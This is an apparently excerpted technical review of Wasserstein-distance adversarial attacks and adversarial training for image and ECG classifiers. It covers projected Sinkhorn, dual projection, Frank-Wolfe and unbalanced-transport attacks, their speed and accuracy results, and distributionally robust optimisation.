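The step size mattered most for projected Sinkhorn. With steps of 0.01 or 0.001, the attack barely lowered accuracy. A step of 1.0 worked better than 0.1 on the first batch of images but caused numerical overflow on many of the others, so Wu and colleagues used 0.1, the value used in 2019. For dual projection, 0.001 was too slow and 0.1 made progress erratic on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so they chose 0.01 there.

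Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct projected Sinkhorn's pixel values, so they let it exceed the permitted range, and a valid version might be even weaker. However, they tested the attack with the sign steps of 2019. They did not include the much stronger version that Hu and colleagues had produced in April 2020 by taking larger steps along the gradient itself. The gap between 65.6% and 3.4% therefore measures progress since 2019, not just the value of exact projection.

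At large radii, the true label may also no longer apply. Wu notes that some of the attacked images in his thesis seem to have changed meaning, which can happen under any threat model if the budget is large enough. At ε = 0.5, the largest MNIST radius in the tests, an attacker can move half of a digit's mass by one pixel. The results at small radii are therefore better evidence of a fault in the classifier.

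### One hundred photographs

Wu and colleagues describe their ImageNet attacks as the first successful ones in a Wasserstein ball. An April 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues does include one attacked ImageNet photograph, which fooled a network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, but reports no accuracy for the dataset.

The ResNet-50 was tested on only 100 photographs. It classified 72 correctly before any attack and 7 after dual projection with ε = 0.005. With so few images, the true accuracy after the attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. That range is still far from the result for projected Sinkhorn, but the sample is too small to show whether dual projection or Frank-Wolfe is stronger, since their results differed by at most one photograph.

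The 38.1% accuracy reported under projected Sinkhorn cannot come from 100 images, because accuracy on 100 images is always a whole percentage. All ten ImageNet values that Wu and colleagues report for this attack match a whole number of images out of 147 (38.1% is 56 of them), so projected Sinkhorn may have run on a slightly different set of photographs. This could shift the accuracy by several points, but it could hardly explain a 31-point difference.

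ImageNet accuracy fell steeply at the smallest radius and then hardly changed. With dual projection, accuracy was 9% at ε = 0.001 and 7% at ε = 0.005. Without the pixel correction, it was 0% at both radii, so the attack had at first succeeded even on the images that were still classified correctly, and the correction then undid it.

### The effect of the pixel-range correction

The correction matters most on MNIST, where many pixels are already white and cannot take in more mass. Accuracy under dual projection was 42.6% before the correction and 63.4% after it at ε = 0.1, and 4.2% before and 13.3% after at ε = 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the difference was three to five percentage points at every radius.

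The uncorrected images are not valid, so the higher figures are the ones to use for measuring robustness. They are probably still too high, because correcting the images only at the end weakens the attack. An attack that stayed within the limit at every step would still have fewer images to choose from than one without the limit, so its result on MNIST at ε = 0.1 would most likely fall between 42.6% and 63.4%.

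The correction badly weakened Frank-Wolfe in one case, when Wu and colleagues ran it against the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2019. Without the correction, the network's accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero as the budget ε grew from 0.1 to 0.5, but with it, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 39.6%. A larger budget gives the attacker more options, so rising accuracy is a sign that the attack is failing. Someone who tested only the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack at ε = 0.5 would have put the network's accuracy at nearly 40%, but corrected dual projection reduced it to 0.6%.

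### Rounds and running time

Both new attacks solved their subproblem in 15 rounds of bisection at every radius on every dataset. Projected Sinkhorn took 80 to 116 rounds on MNIST, 33 to 79 on CIFAR-10 and 42 to 72 on ImageNet.

On a P100 GPU, a round of dual projection also ran five to seven times as fast as a round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. A round of the Frank-Wolfe subproblem was two to three times faster than a round of dual projection because it needs no sorting.

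Multiplying the two savings gives a rough speed-up for a whole projection. The comparison here is with projected Sinkhorn at its strongest working setting, which needed 79 rounds on CIFAR-10 and about 71 on ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dual projection | 26 to 37 times faster | about 9 times faster |
| Frank-Wolfe subproblem | 50 to 110 times faster | 19 to 28 times faster |

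These ratios depend on the graphics card. When Wu and colleagues repeated the timing on an RTX 2080 Ti, a round of projected Sinkhorn on ImageNet was slightly faster than a round of dual projection, but took at least twice as long as a round of Frank-Wolfe. They found GPU timings somewhat inconsistent between machines and did not find a specific cause. Dual projection would still have finished first on that card, because it needs about a fifth as many rounds.

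The ratios also leave out the pixel-range correction, which takes thousands of rounds per image. An evaluation needs this correction only once per image, but a training run that corrected every attacked image would lose most of the speedup from the faster attacks.

### Why the 2019 perturbations traced outlines

Wong and colleagues had attributed the outlines in their perturbations to the threat model, but Wu and colleagues attributed them to the entropy term. To test this, Wu and colleagues kept the Frank-Wolfe attack, the radius and the transport cost fixed and changed only γ, the strength of the entropy term. With γ = 0.001, the attack changed a few scattered pixels and showed no trace of the object. With γ = 10, the perturbations followed the outlines of the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 objects. Dual projection, which has no entropy term, also changed only a few pixels. Since all these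 images come from the same Wasserstein ball, the ball itself cannot be the cause of the outlines.

A row of six pixels, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), shows how spreading mass changes an image at its edges. If every pixel sends a tenth of its mass to each neighbour, pixel 2 sends away 0.2 and receives 0.2, so it does not change. Pixel 1 does not change either, because it sends and receives 0.1. Pixel 3 sends away 0.2 but receives only 0.1, because the pixel to its right is black and has no mass to send. The result is (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which differs from the original only at the border between white and black.

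This calculation doesn't involve the classifier, so a strongly regularised attack would trace the same edge for any network. It also wastes most of its budget, moving 0.5 units of mass to make a change that needs only 0.1. This is why Wu and colleagues regard the outlines as evidence that the regularisation was too strong, and why such an attack needs a larger nominal radius to succeed.

The match with the 2019 pictures isn't perfect. To make the outlines clear with projected Sinkhorn, Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of size 0.01. With the 2019 step size of 0.1, the perturbations were often blurry and did not necessarily follow the shapes, although they still covered many more pixels than those from the new attacks. Wu and colleagues think a small difference in how the two teams normalised the gradient may explain this.

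### Training on Frank-Wolfe attacks

Wu and colleagues also used the Frank-Wolfe attack for adversarial training, because it was the fastest and needed no step size. They trained the MNIST network with 40 steps per image at a fixed radius of 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 network with at most 30 steps at a radius of 0.005. They compared these networks with the two that Wong and colleagues had trained using projected Sinkhorn.

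| Dataset and attack | 2019 network | Frank-Wolfe-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.5, projected Sinkhorn | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.5, dual projection | 0.6 | 59.7 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.5, Frank-Wolfe | 39.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005, projected Sinkhorn | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005, dual projection | 42.2 | 56.8 |
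| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005, Frank-Wolfe | 41.2 | 62.6 |

The projected Sinkhorn rows give the lowest accuracy among the entropy settings that ran. Dual projection shows a gap between the old and new networks of 59 points on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, although they look equally robust under projected Sinkhorn alone.

On MNIST, the 2019 adversarial training had made the network easier to attack. At ε = 0.1, dual projection left the standard network with 63.4% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 1.1%. Training had apparently made the network more resistant to the diffuse perturbations that projected Sinkhorn produces but more sensitive to concentrated ones. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 training did protect the network. At ε = 0.005, the standard network kept only 3.4% accuracy, while the trained one kept more than 40%.

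The new networks may also have overfitted a little to the attack they were trained on. Frank-Wolfe and dual projection were almost equally strong against the standard CIFAR-10 network, but the network trained on Frank-Wolfe was about six points less accurate under dual projection than under Frank-Wolfe. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of 59.7% and 56.8% "against all three attacks", but each figure is the lowest of three accuracies measured separately. An attacker who tried all three methods on each image could lower accuracy further, because different methods may fool different images.

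Training collapsed when Wu and colleagues raised the MNIST training radius to 0.4 or 0.5. At those radii, an ordinary network classifies almost no attacked images correctly, so a network just starting to learn may get nothing useful from them. Starting with a small radius and increasing it might help. Wong and colleagues did this in 2019, but with a much weaker attack.

These experiments did not include an ImageNet network, but the earlier estimate for projected Sinkhorn, 50 to 90 days per ImageNet epoch on one A100, can be adjusted for the faster attack. With 30 steps instead of 50, 15 rounds per step and rounds that run four to six times as fast, an epoch would take roughly two and a half to five and a half days. If the rounds are only twice as fast, as on the RTX 2080 Ti, it could take up to 11 days. These estimates exclude the classifier's own computation and the pixel-range correction,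 which would need at least 17 times as many rounds as the attack itself. Even so, training on ImageNet with uncorrected images looks expensive but feasible for a laboratory with a few dozen cards.

### Comparing radii between papers

The three attack papers from 2019 and 2020 report radii from 0.001 to 1,600, partly because the attacks differ in strength but mainly because the papers use different units. Wong et al. and Wu et al. measure the transport cost as a share of the image's total mass. Hu et al. multiply this share by the number of pixels, so their value of 100 on MNIST corresponds to ε = 100/784, or about 0.13.

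With this conversion, the two strong attacks from 2020 can be compared on the same networks. The code release *improved wasserstein* (Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020) and Wu and colleagues' *fast wasserstein adversarial* both include the standard and the adversarially trained MNIST networks from 2019.

On the standard network, the attacks are about equally strong. Hu and colleagues needed a mean radius of 0.135 to fool it. Wu and colleagues do not report a mean, but the area under their accuracy curve for dual projection, interpolated linearly between the measured points, is about 0.13. An approximate projection with well-chosen steps can therefore match an exact one here, at least when the exact attack has to correct its pixel values at the end.

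On the adversarially trained network, dual projection is far stronger than Hu and colleagues' attack. Their attack left 39% accuracy at ε = 0.13, while dual projection left 1.1% at the smaller radius of 0.1. The likely reason is again the entropy term. Hu and colleagues kept it, so their perturbations were probably still similar to the ones used in training.

The two teams' trained networks are harder to rank, because neither team tested its network against the other's new attack. Hu and colleagues' MNIST network kept 67% accuracy at ε of about 0.26. Wu and colleagues' network kept 87.8% at 0.2 and 80.2% at 0.3, and was three percentage points more accurate on unaltered digits. These results favour Wu and colleagues' network, which was trained on Frank-Wolfe, but testing both networks against both attacks would give better evidence.

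The conversion is uncertain for colour images. Hu and colleagues' written definition scales each colour channel to a total mass of 1 and adds the three distances, whereas Wu and colleagues divide by the mass of the whole image. If the channels are equally bright, the same perturbation has three times the distance under the first definition. It is also unclear whether the pixel count for CIFAR-10 is 1,024 or 3,072. A value of 100 could therefore correspond to anything from 0.01 to 0.1 in Wu and colleagues' units, and two of the four combinations of definition and pixel count give 0.033. If 0.033 is correct, Hu and colleagues' attack left the 2019 CIFAR-10 network with 68% accuracy at a radius of 0.0033, where dual projection would leave about 54%.

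Image size also affects how much change a given radius allows, because the transport cost measures distance in pixels. If a 32-pixel-wide image is enlarged to 224 pixels, moving part of an object by a tenth of the image's width has seven times the transport cost. Relative to image size, a radius of 0.005 on ImageNet is therefore comparable to about 0.0007 on CIFAR-10.

Some later work used the 2019 radius on photographs without such an adjustment. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) tested a method for recovering the original image from an attacked one, and used Wong and colleagues' attack on a subset of ImageNet with ε = 0.1 and up to 400 steps. The method worked less well on these images than on those from the paper's ℓp attacks. The radius is 20 times the largest that Wu and colleagues tried on ImageNet, but the perturbations were probably much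 smaller than the radius, since projected Sinkhorn tends to stop well inside the ball.

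## Unbalanced transport and other cheaper formulations since 2020

The attacks of 2019 and 2020 all use balanced transport, in which the plan's row and column totals must match the two images exactly. Subramanyam replaced these constraints with penalties in an attack published in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2022. The idea had already appeared in Chaudhuri's thesis *Sinkhorn attacks* (2021), which Subramanyam supervised and which reports stronger attacks with less computation.

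### Penalties in place of equal mass

Subramanyam regards the earlier practice of scaling every image to a total mass of 1 as a loss of information and minimises a sum of penalties instead:

Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ + τ KL(a, x) + τ KL(b, z) + (κ/2)‖z − w‖₂².

Here a and b are the plan's row and column totals, x is the original image, w is the image after a gradient step and z is the attacked image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(b, z) = Σⱼ (bⱼ log(bⱼ/zⱼ) − bⱼ + zⱼ), which is zero when b and z are equal and grows as they move apart. The constant τ sets the price of a mismatch, and κ sets the weight of staying close to w. (The 2022 paper writes η for γ and γ for κ.)

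Each iteration works with one multiplier per row, αᵢ, and one per column, βⱼ:

1. αᵢ = γτ/(γ + τ) · (log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp((βⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/γ))
2. βⱼ = γτ/(γ + τ) · (log zⱼ − log Σᵢ exp((αᵢ − Cᵢⱼ)/γ))
3. zⱼ = wⱼ + (τ/κ)(exp(−βⱼ/τ) − 1)

β appears only inside exponentials here, so the column step needs logarithms instead of the Lambert W function, and there is no budget multiplier ψ to search for. The first step, written in terms of the scaling factors uᵢ = exp(αᵢ/γ), is the ordinary Sinkhorn row step raised to the power τ/(τ + γ). As τ grows, this power approaches 1 and the transport becomes balanced.

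The third formula follows from the penalised problem, because exp(−βⱼ/τ) equals bⱼ/zⱼ. Subramanyam's printed version leaves out the −1, and the derivative printed just before it implies a minus sign instead of a plus. The pseudocode divides the previous α and β by τ, where the derivation divides by the entropy strength. The penalised problem is therefore a better starting point for reimplementing the attack.

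Subramanyam used γ = 0.001, τ = 0.01, κ = 0.5 and a gradient step of 0.02, with 10 PGD steps and 10 Sinkhorn iterations per step. According to the convergence proof, each update reduces the error in the multipliers to at most τ/(τ + γ), about 0.91, of its previous value. Ten updates are therefore guaranteed only to bring the error below 39% of its starting value. The underlying proof also assumes that both images stay fixed, whereas z changes here.

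### How much the penalty restrains the attacker

Suppose that all the mass of x is on one pixel and all the mass of z is on another, at a distance d. A balanced plan must move the whole unit. A penalised plan can move only m units and pay for the mismatch. Ignoring the small entropy term, its cost is

md + 2τ(m log m − m + 1),

which is lowest at m = exp(−d/(2τ)). With τ = 0.01 and neighbouring pixels a distance of 1 apart, m is about 2 × 10⁻²². Practically nothing moves, because letting the mass vanish at one pixel and appear at the other costs only 0.02. If the distances are scaled so that an MNIST image has a width of 1, about 16% of the mass moves between neighbours. Subramanyam defines the cost as the distance between pixel coordinates and gives no scale.

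When almost no mass moves, the third update corrects a black pixel far more than a bright one. The ratio τ/κ is 0.02, the same as the gradient step. If a gradient step raises a black pixel to 0.02, the plan delivers nothing there, so the correction is −0.02 and the pixel returns to black. A pixel that has gone from 0.8 to 0.82 keeps about 0.81 in the plan, and the correction is less than 0.001. Over ten steps, this brighter pixel could drift by almost 0.2.

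Subramanyam found that the largest changes were in small local patches in the bright foreground of the images, and took these patches as a sign that mass was moving over short distances. But the calculation above suggests that the penalty could concentrate changes in the foreground even if no mass moved.

The attack uses ε = 0.2 only as a stopping rule. The program rescales the plan to a total of 1 and stops when the transport cost is at most 0.2 or the iterations run out. Since the plan's totals need not match either image, this cost is a poor measure of how far apart the images are. For example, if z is half as bright as x everywhere, the best plan leaves all its mass in place and has a transport cost of zero. Hu and colleagues had ruled out this kind of dimming by requiring equal mass.

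### Three minutes against forty-three

On a Tesla V100 GPU, the new attack took 3.2 minutes to break the MNIST dataset, compared with 43 minutes for the attack by Hu and colleagues. It lowered a standard network's accuracy from 98.9% to 1.7% on MNIST, and to zero on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The accuracy of the networks that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2019 fell to zero on MNIST and 0.67% on CIFAR-10.

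Most of the 13-fold saving probably comes from running fewer iterations. The attack runs at most 100 Sinkhorn iterations per image, while projected Sinkhorn averaged 92 rounds for a single projection on MNIST in one of the 2020 tests. The individual iterations are not especially fast, because Subramanyam uses a full cost matrix, which for an MNIST image has 31 times as many entries as a 5 × 5 window.

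Hu and colleagues' attack enforces a budget and a fixed total mass, whereas the faster attack returns an image at an unknown Wasserstein distance, possibly with a different total mass. Subramanyam acknowledges that the distances are not comparable with those in the earlier papers. The time comparison also leaves out the two attacks by Wu and colleagues, which already needed only 15 rounds per step in 2020.

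A fairer test would scale the finished images to equal mass, compute their exact distances with a linear-programming solver and plot accuracy against distance, reporting the change in total brightness separately. Until someone runs this test, we can conclude from the 3.2 minutes only that a loosely constrained attack is quick, as ℓ∞ attacks already were. In Subramanyam's own comparison, an ℓ∞ attack using ten sign steps with momentum and a radius of 0.2 reduced the standard MNIST network's accuracy to 3.2%.

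### Training on the penalised attack

For adversarial training on MNIST, Subramanyam raised the number of PGD steps to 20, reasoning that training images do not need to look unaltered. The trained network kept 98.0% accuracy on unaltered digits. The table compares its performance with that of four other networks against ℓp attacks with radii up to 0.3. AutoAttack is a group of attacks that researchers often use as a standard test, and Carlini–Wagner is an attack that looks for the smallest successful change.

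| Attack | Standard | ℓ∞-robust | Wong et al. | Hu et al. | Subramanyam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Sign attack with momentum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 90.2 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 85.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 6.2 | 88.6 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 93.7 |

Two of these networks had trained on attacks with a real Wasserstein budget, and the sign attack reduced both to less than 1% accuracy. Subramanyam's network still classified 90% of the digits correctly, most likely because its training images contained large changes to individual pixels, as in an ℓ∞ attack. It also beat the ℓ∞-robust network under the attack by Hu and colleagues, by a margin that grew with distance, so its training gave some protection against Wasserstein attacks.

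The results on Fashion-MNIST were weaker. Training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.8% to 50.2% but left it at 10%, no better than guessing, under Carlini–Wagner. Training also did not help with real movements. On MNIST digits shifted by a fifth of their width, the standard network reached 47.9% accuracy and the trained one 42.8%. Hu and colleagues had found a similar result for their own defence.

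Subramanyam also tested the attack on images larger than 32 × 32 pixels, using Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of 64 × 64 images. The attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 61.6% to 3.35%. Adversarial training used only 2 PGD steps per image, and Subramanyam limited it to 50 epochs because each took so long. The trained network classified 25.15% of the attacked images correctly, and its accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, at 61.5%.

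The loss on unaltered images was small because the training objective gave a weight of 0.9 to classifying those images and only 0.1 to a term that kept the network's features similar before and after an attack. Subramanyam warns that training may not converge if the attacked images are given more weight.

The full cost matrix has 16.8 million entries per colour channel at 64 × 64 pixels and 2.5 billion, 150 times as many, at 224 × 224. ImageNet also has about 13 times as many training images as Tiny ImageNet. By this count, a training epoch on ImageNet would take some 1,900 times as many matrix operations as one on Tiny ImageNet, where epochs were already too slow.

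### Faster ways to compute transport

Several methods compare images by transport without using the full matrix. An attacker also needs each PGD step to end inside the allowed set, which computing the distance quickly does not ensure. The table gives the number of arithmetic operations for one pass over a single 224 × 224 pixel colour channel.

| Method | Operations per pass | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
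| Full matrix | 2,500 million | Distance or projection |
| Separable filters | 22 million | Distance or projection |
| 5 × 5 window | 1.3 million | Projection with short moves only |
| Sliced distance, 100 directions | 10 million | Distance |
| Quadtree distance | 0.1 million | Distance |
| Displacements from the original | 0.1 million | Projection onto a smaller set |

The image attacks by Wong, Hu, Wu, Subramanyam and their colleagues use only the full matrix or the window. The other four methods do not seem to be established in Wasserstein attacks on images.

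**Separable filters** are the closest to being usable. If the cost is city-block distance, the entry of K for a move of r rows and c columns is exp(−ψ(|r| + |c|)), the product of a row factor and a column factor. Multiplying by K then takes one pass along the columns and one along the rows, without storing K. Squared straight-line distance also splits this way, but the unsquared distance used in the 2019 experiments does not.

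This would speed up projected Sinkhorn itself. The Newton step for ψ needs sums weighted by the cost, |r| + |c|, and by its square, r² + 2|r||c| + c², and both split into a few separable terms. A round would take about seven separable products in total and let mass move across the whole photograph. It would still need the Lambert W function, and a large λ would still cause overflow.

The Frank-Wolfe step could use the same filters. The gradient table in that attack has identical rows, so the softmin plan also consists of row factors, column factors and a fixed kernel, and the attack could average images instead of plans. With γ = 0.001, the computation would have to use logarithms throughout to avoid underflow. Dual projection could not use the filters because it has to sort the entries of each row.

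**Sliced distances** replace a two-dimensional transport problem with many one-dimensional ones. The program projects the pixels onto a line, computes the transport distance along it from cumulative sums, and averages the results over many directions. The pixels fall in the same order along a given line for every image, so each direction needs only one sort.

Movements can cancel in the sliced distance. Suppose a two-by-two block of pixels has half of its mass in the top left corner and half in the bottom right, and the halves move to the other two corners, one to each. Each half travels one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. But the row and column totals stay the same, so the horizontal and vertical slices do not change. Averaged over all directions, the sliced distance is 0.37. For a one-pixel shift of a whole image, which also has a Wasserstein distance of 1, it is 0.64, so no single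 factor converts one distance to the other. Because the sliced distance is never larger than the true one, an attack that stays within a sliced budget may exceed the Wasserstein budget. There is also no simple formula for projecting onto the sliced ball.

**Tree-based distances** instead overestimate how far mass has to move. A quadtree repeatedly divides the image into quarters, down to single pixels. Mass moves along the branches of the tree, and the distance is the sum of the differences in total mass between corresponding blocks, weighted by branch length. For eight pixels in a row and a binary tree, branch lengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 ensure that no distance is too short. But the adjacent pixels 4 and 5 are 7 apart, because the only route between them goes through the top of the tree.

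An attacker who keeps to such a tree budget stays inside the Wasserstein ball but can move very little across the middle of the image. Projection again has no simple formula and must be solved as an optimisation problem, because every pixel belongs to several overlapping blocks.

**Linearised transport** describes each image by where the mass of a reference image moves to produce it. This requires solving one transport problem per image, after which comparing two images only requires comparing their displacements. An attacker could avoid solving that problem by using the original image as the reference. Each pixel i then gets a displacement vector vᵢ, the size of the attack is √(Σᵢ xᵢ‖vᵢ‖²), and projection multiplies all the vectors by the same factor.

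For an image with total mass 1, this size is at least the average distance travelled, so the displaced mass stays within the Wasserstein budget. Depositing the mass on the pixel grid can raise the straight-line transport cost by a factor of up to √2, but the attacker can compensate by using a smaller radius. However, each pixel can send its mass in only one direction, so the attack can't reproduce a blur. The pixel-range constraint would also need separate treatment. The spatial attack from 2018 also searched over displacements, but it resampled pixel values instead of moving mass.

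### One-dimensional signals

Optimal transport takes the least computation in one dimension, and Wang and colleagues used this in 2023 to attack electrocardiogram classifiers. They described theirs as the first Wasserstein attack on time series.

After each PGD step, Wang and colleagues move the altered signal down the gradient of its distance from the original until it is within the bound. The resulting signal is not necessarily the nearest one inside the ball, and the projection fails if the descent takes too many steps. Because long descents were slow and often ended at a poor signal, they added a first stage that clips every value to an ℓ∞ ball around the original.

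They attacked four kinds of network. The best success rates, meaning the share of signals whose label changed, were:

| Dataset | Values per signal | Classes | Test signals | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 96 | 2 | 100 | 62% |
| ECG5000 | 160 | 5 | 4,500 | 100% |
| ECGFiveDays | 136 | 2 | 861 | 74% |

As the Wasserstein bound grew, the success rate first rose and then fell. The fall happened because the search failed, as with the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack, so the 62% and 74% figures are weak evidence that the remaining signals are safe. The two-stage projection generally did better than descent alone if the clipping range was well chosen.

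Wang and colleagues also compared their attack with ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, setting the ℓ∞ radius to the largest change to any single value in the Wasserstein examples. A Wasserstein bound of 0.01, for example, corresponded to a radius of 0.2. The Wasserstein attack succeeded more often in most settings. But the ℓ∞ ball contains all of the Wasserstein examples, so a perfect ℓ∞ attack would have succeeded at least as often. The ℓ∞ PGD attack therefore missed many adversarial signals, perhaps because the Wasserstein constraint led the search in a more useful direction.

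The Wasserstein attack was also slower than ℓ∞ PGD, though the extra time was negligible where the two bounds were nearly equal. An attacker could speed up the projection by projecting the cumulative sums of the change directly onto an ℓ1 ball. Suppose a step changes a signal by (−0.3, 0, 0.3, 0). The cumulative sums are (−0.3, −0.3, 0, 0), and the distance is 0.6. With a bound of 0.2, the projection shrinks the sums to (−0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), so the change becomes (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0). This method always ends inside the ball, but it finds the nearest cumulative sums rather than the nearest signal.

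### Full ImageNet and the robustness benchmarks

The first successful attacks on ImageNet photographs, in 2020, covered only 100 images. A limited search of preprints found no work from 2025 or 2026 that attacks or trains networks on the full dataset under a pixel-mass budget, though it may have missed some.

Recent papers with "Wasserstein" in the title can be misleading here. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) reports results on ImageNet, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains against a Wasserstein attack, but the transport in both moves probability over a set of images, not brightness between pixels.

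*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) includes an attack that compares single images by Wasserstein distance. It targets scores that estimate how much a network depends on having seen a particular training image. The attack starts from a black image and sets the pixels one by one, using eight rounds of binary search for each, to get as far as possible from the original. It needs no projection because it doesn't limit the distance. Each round compares two distances, so even a 28 × 28 greyscale image takes 12,544 distance computations.

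The main leaderboards for robust classifiers don't appear to test for pixel-mass attacks either. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks more than 120 networks by their accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and under common corruptions such as noise, and leaves room for other threat models later. The broader *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types named in its introduction are ℓp attacks, colour changes, spatial and elastic distortions, changes to JPEG compression, and attacks bounded by a learned measure of visual similarity. In the worst case over all the attacks, every network did worse than random guessing.

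Adding a Wasserstein attack to that second leaderboard would require running it on 16 networks and adversarially training new reference networks, possibly one for each attack strength. The reference networks are needed because Dai and colleagues score each defence relative to the best accuracy that any network can reach against the same attack, which they estimate by adversarial training.

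## Perturbing the data distribution instead of each image, 2018 to 2026

Distributionally robust optimisation aims to train a model that performs well on its training data and on every data distribution within a set Wasserstein distance of it. Here, the distance is based on moving probability mass between whole images.

| | Pixel-mass attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Brightness of a pixel | Probability of an image |
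| Moves between | Pixels of one image | Whole images |
| Cost of a move | Distance between the pixels | Usually a norm of the difference between the images |
| Budget | One for each image | One for the whole dataset |

In a dataset of N images, each image usually has probability 1/N. Moving all of an image's probability to an altered copy replaces the image with that copy. The label stays the same because changing it has infinite transport cost.

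### A budget shared by two images

Suppose a dataset has two images, A and B, and a network classifies both correctly. The misclassified image nearest to A is 0.5 away, and the one nearest to B is 0.9 away. An attacker who may move each image by at most 0.3 cannot fool the network on either.

If the limit of 0.3 applies to the average distance instead, moving A across the decision boundary uses only 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, so the attacker can make the network get A wrong. The remaining 0.05 is enough to move 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056, of the probability from B. This is a ninth of B's probability, so the attacker moves B across the boundary one time in nine. The network's accuracy falls from 100% to 44%.

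An exponent p determines how unevenly the attacker can distribute the perturbation across images. The average of the distances raised to the power p may not exceed εᵖ. With p = 2, moving A completely would add 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125 to this average, above the limit of 0.09. The attacker can therefore move only 0.36 of the probability, all of it from A, and accuracy falls to 64%. As p goes to infinity, the rule becomes a separate limit of ε for each image, which is the usual threat model for norm attacks.

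A shared budget also lets the attacker save on images that the network already gets wrong, since leaving them alone costs nothing.

### A separate search for each image

The ball of distributions is far too large to search directly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided this with a duality result. Let P₀ be the data distribution, c(z, x) the cost of moving probability from image x to image z, and ρ the budget. Then

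max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[L] = min over ψ ≥ 0 of { ψρ + E_P₀[φ(x)] },

where φ(x) = max over z of { L(θ, z, y) − ψ c(z, x) }.

The budget multiplier ψ is again the penalty per unit of transport. Only the budget links the images, so once ψ is fixed, the attacker can find the best z for each image separately. Wu and colleagues' dual projection separates the rows of a transport plan for the same reason.

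This method also solves the two-image example. With p = 1 and a loss of 1 for each misclassification, the minimum is at ψ = 1/0.9, about 1.11, where the penalty for moving B equals the loss from misclassifying it. The budget term is then 1.11 × 0.3 = 0.333. Moving A gains 1 − 1.11 × 0.5 = 0.444, which is halved because A is one of two images, and moving B gains nothing. The total is 0.556, an accuracy of 44%, as before.

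For training, Sinha and colleagues chose ψ in advance and used the squared Euclidean distance as the cost. Each training image x goes through three steps:

1. Start the search at z = x.
2. Take 15 gradient steps that raise L(θ, z, y) − ψ‖z − x‖².
3. Update the network's parameters on z.

The penalty keeps z near x, so the method needs no projection and therefore no Sinkhorn iterations. The average squared distance between z and x then gives the budget ρ that corresponds to the chosen penalty weight. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods of the time.

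### When the search is concave, and what follows

Gradient steps reliably find the maximum if the function they climb is concave. The loss of a neural network is not, but subtracting a steep enough penalty can make it so. Let h be the largest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. The penalty ψ‖z − x‖² has a curvature of 2ψ in every direction, so the search is strongly concave when ψ > h/2. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as ψ ≥ h, for any cost with a curvature of at least 1.)

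In one dimension, suppose the loss at a distance t from the original is t + 2t², so h = 4. The attacker maximises t + 2t² − ψt², and the best distance is t = 1/(2ψ − 4). The image moves by 0.5 at ψ = 3 and by about 0.06 at ψ = 10. At ψ = 2 or below there is no maximum, because the objective keeps increasing with t.

The condition rules out networks with ReLUs, because their gradient can jump, so no finite h exists. Sinha and colleagues instead used exponential linear units, which are smooth at zero. With a smooth network and a large enough penalty, training converges at the same rate as ordinary training.

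The method also provides a guarantee. With high probability over the choice of training data, every distribution P within a budget ρ of the true data distribution satisfies

E_P[L] ≤ ψρ + (average of φ over the training images) + an error term.

This bound holds for any ρ and is tightest at the budget the training attack used. It limits the average loss, so unlike a certificate for a single image, it doesn't rule out an attack on any particular image, but it does limit how many attacks can succeed. With cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so a worst-case average loss of 0.07 means at most about 10% of the images are misclassified.

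The error term depends on how many different functions the network can represent, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses. For a fixed set of test images, the term drops out and the average of φ over those images gives the bound. But computing φ still requires finding the true maximum. In their MNIST experiment, the search was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, the gradient steps may have stopped before reaching the maximum, which would make the computed bound too low.

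All networks in that experiment reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. The network trained with the penalty resisted small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as well as or better than networks trained with PGD or single-step attacks, but it did worse against large ones. Large budgets correspond to low penalty weights, at which the search is no longer concave and the method has no guarantee.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, extended the statistical theory to more of the transport costs used in practice. One such cost is zero inside a small ball around each image and rises outside it, so an attacker can leave the ball to reach an especially damaging image just outside. The theory also covers training that gives more weight to the hardest images.

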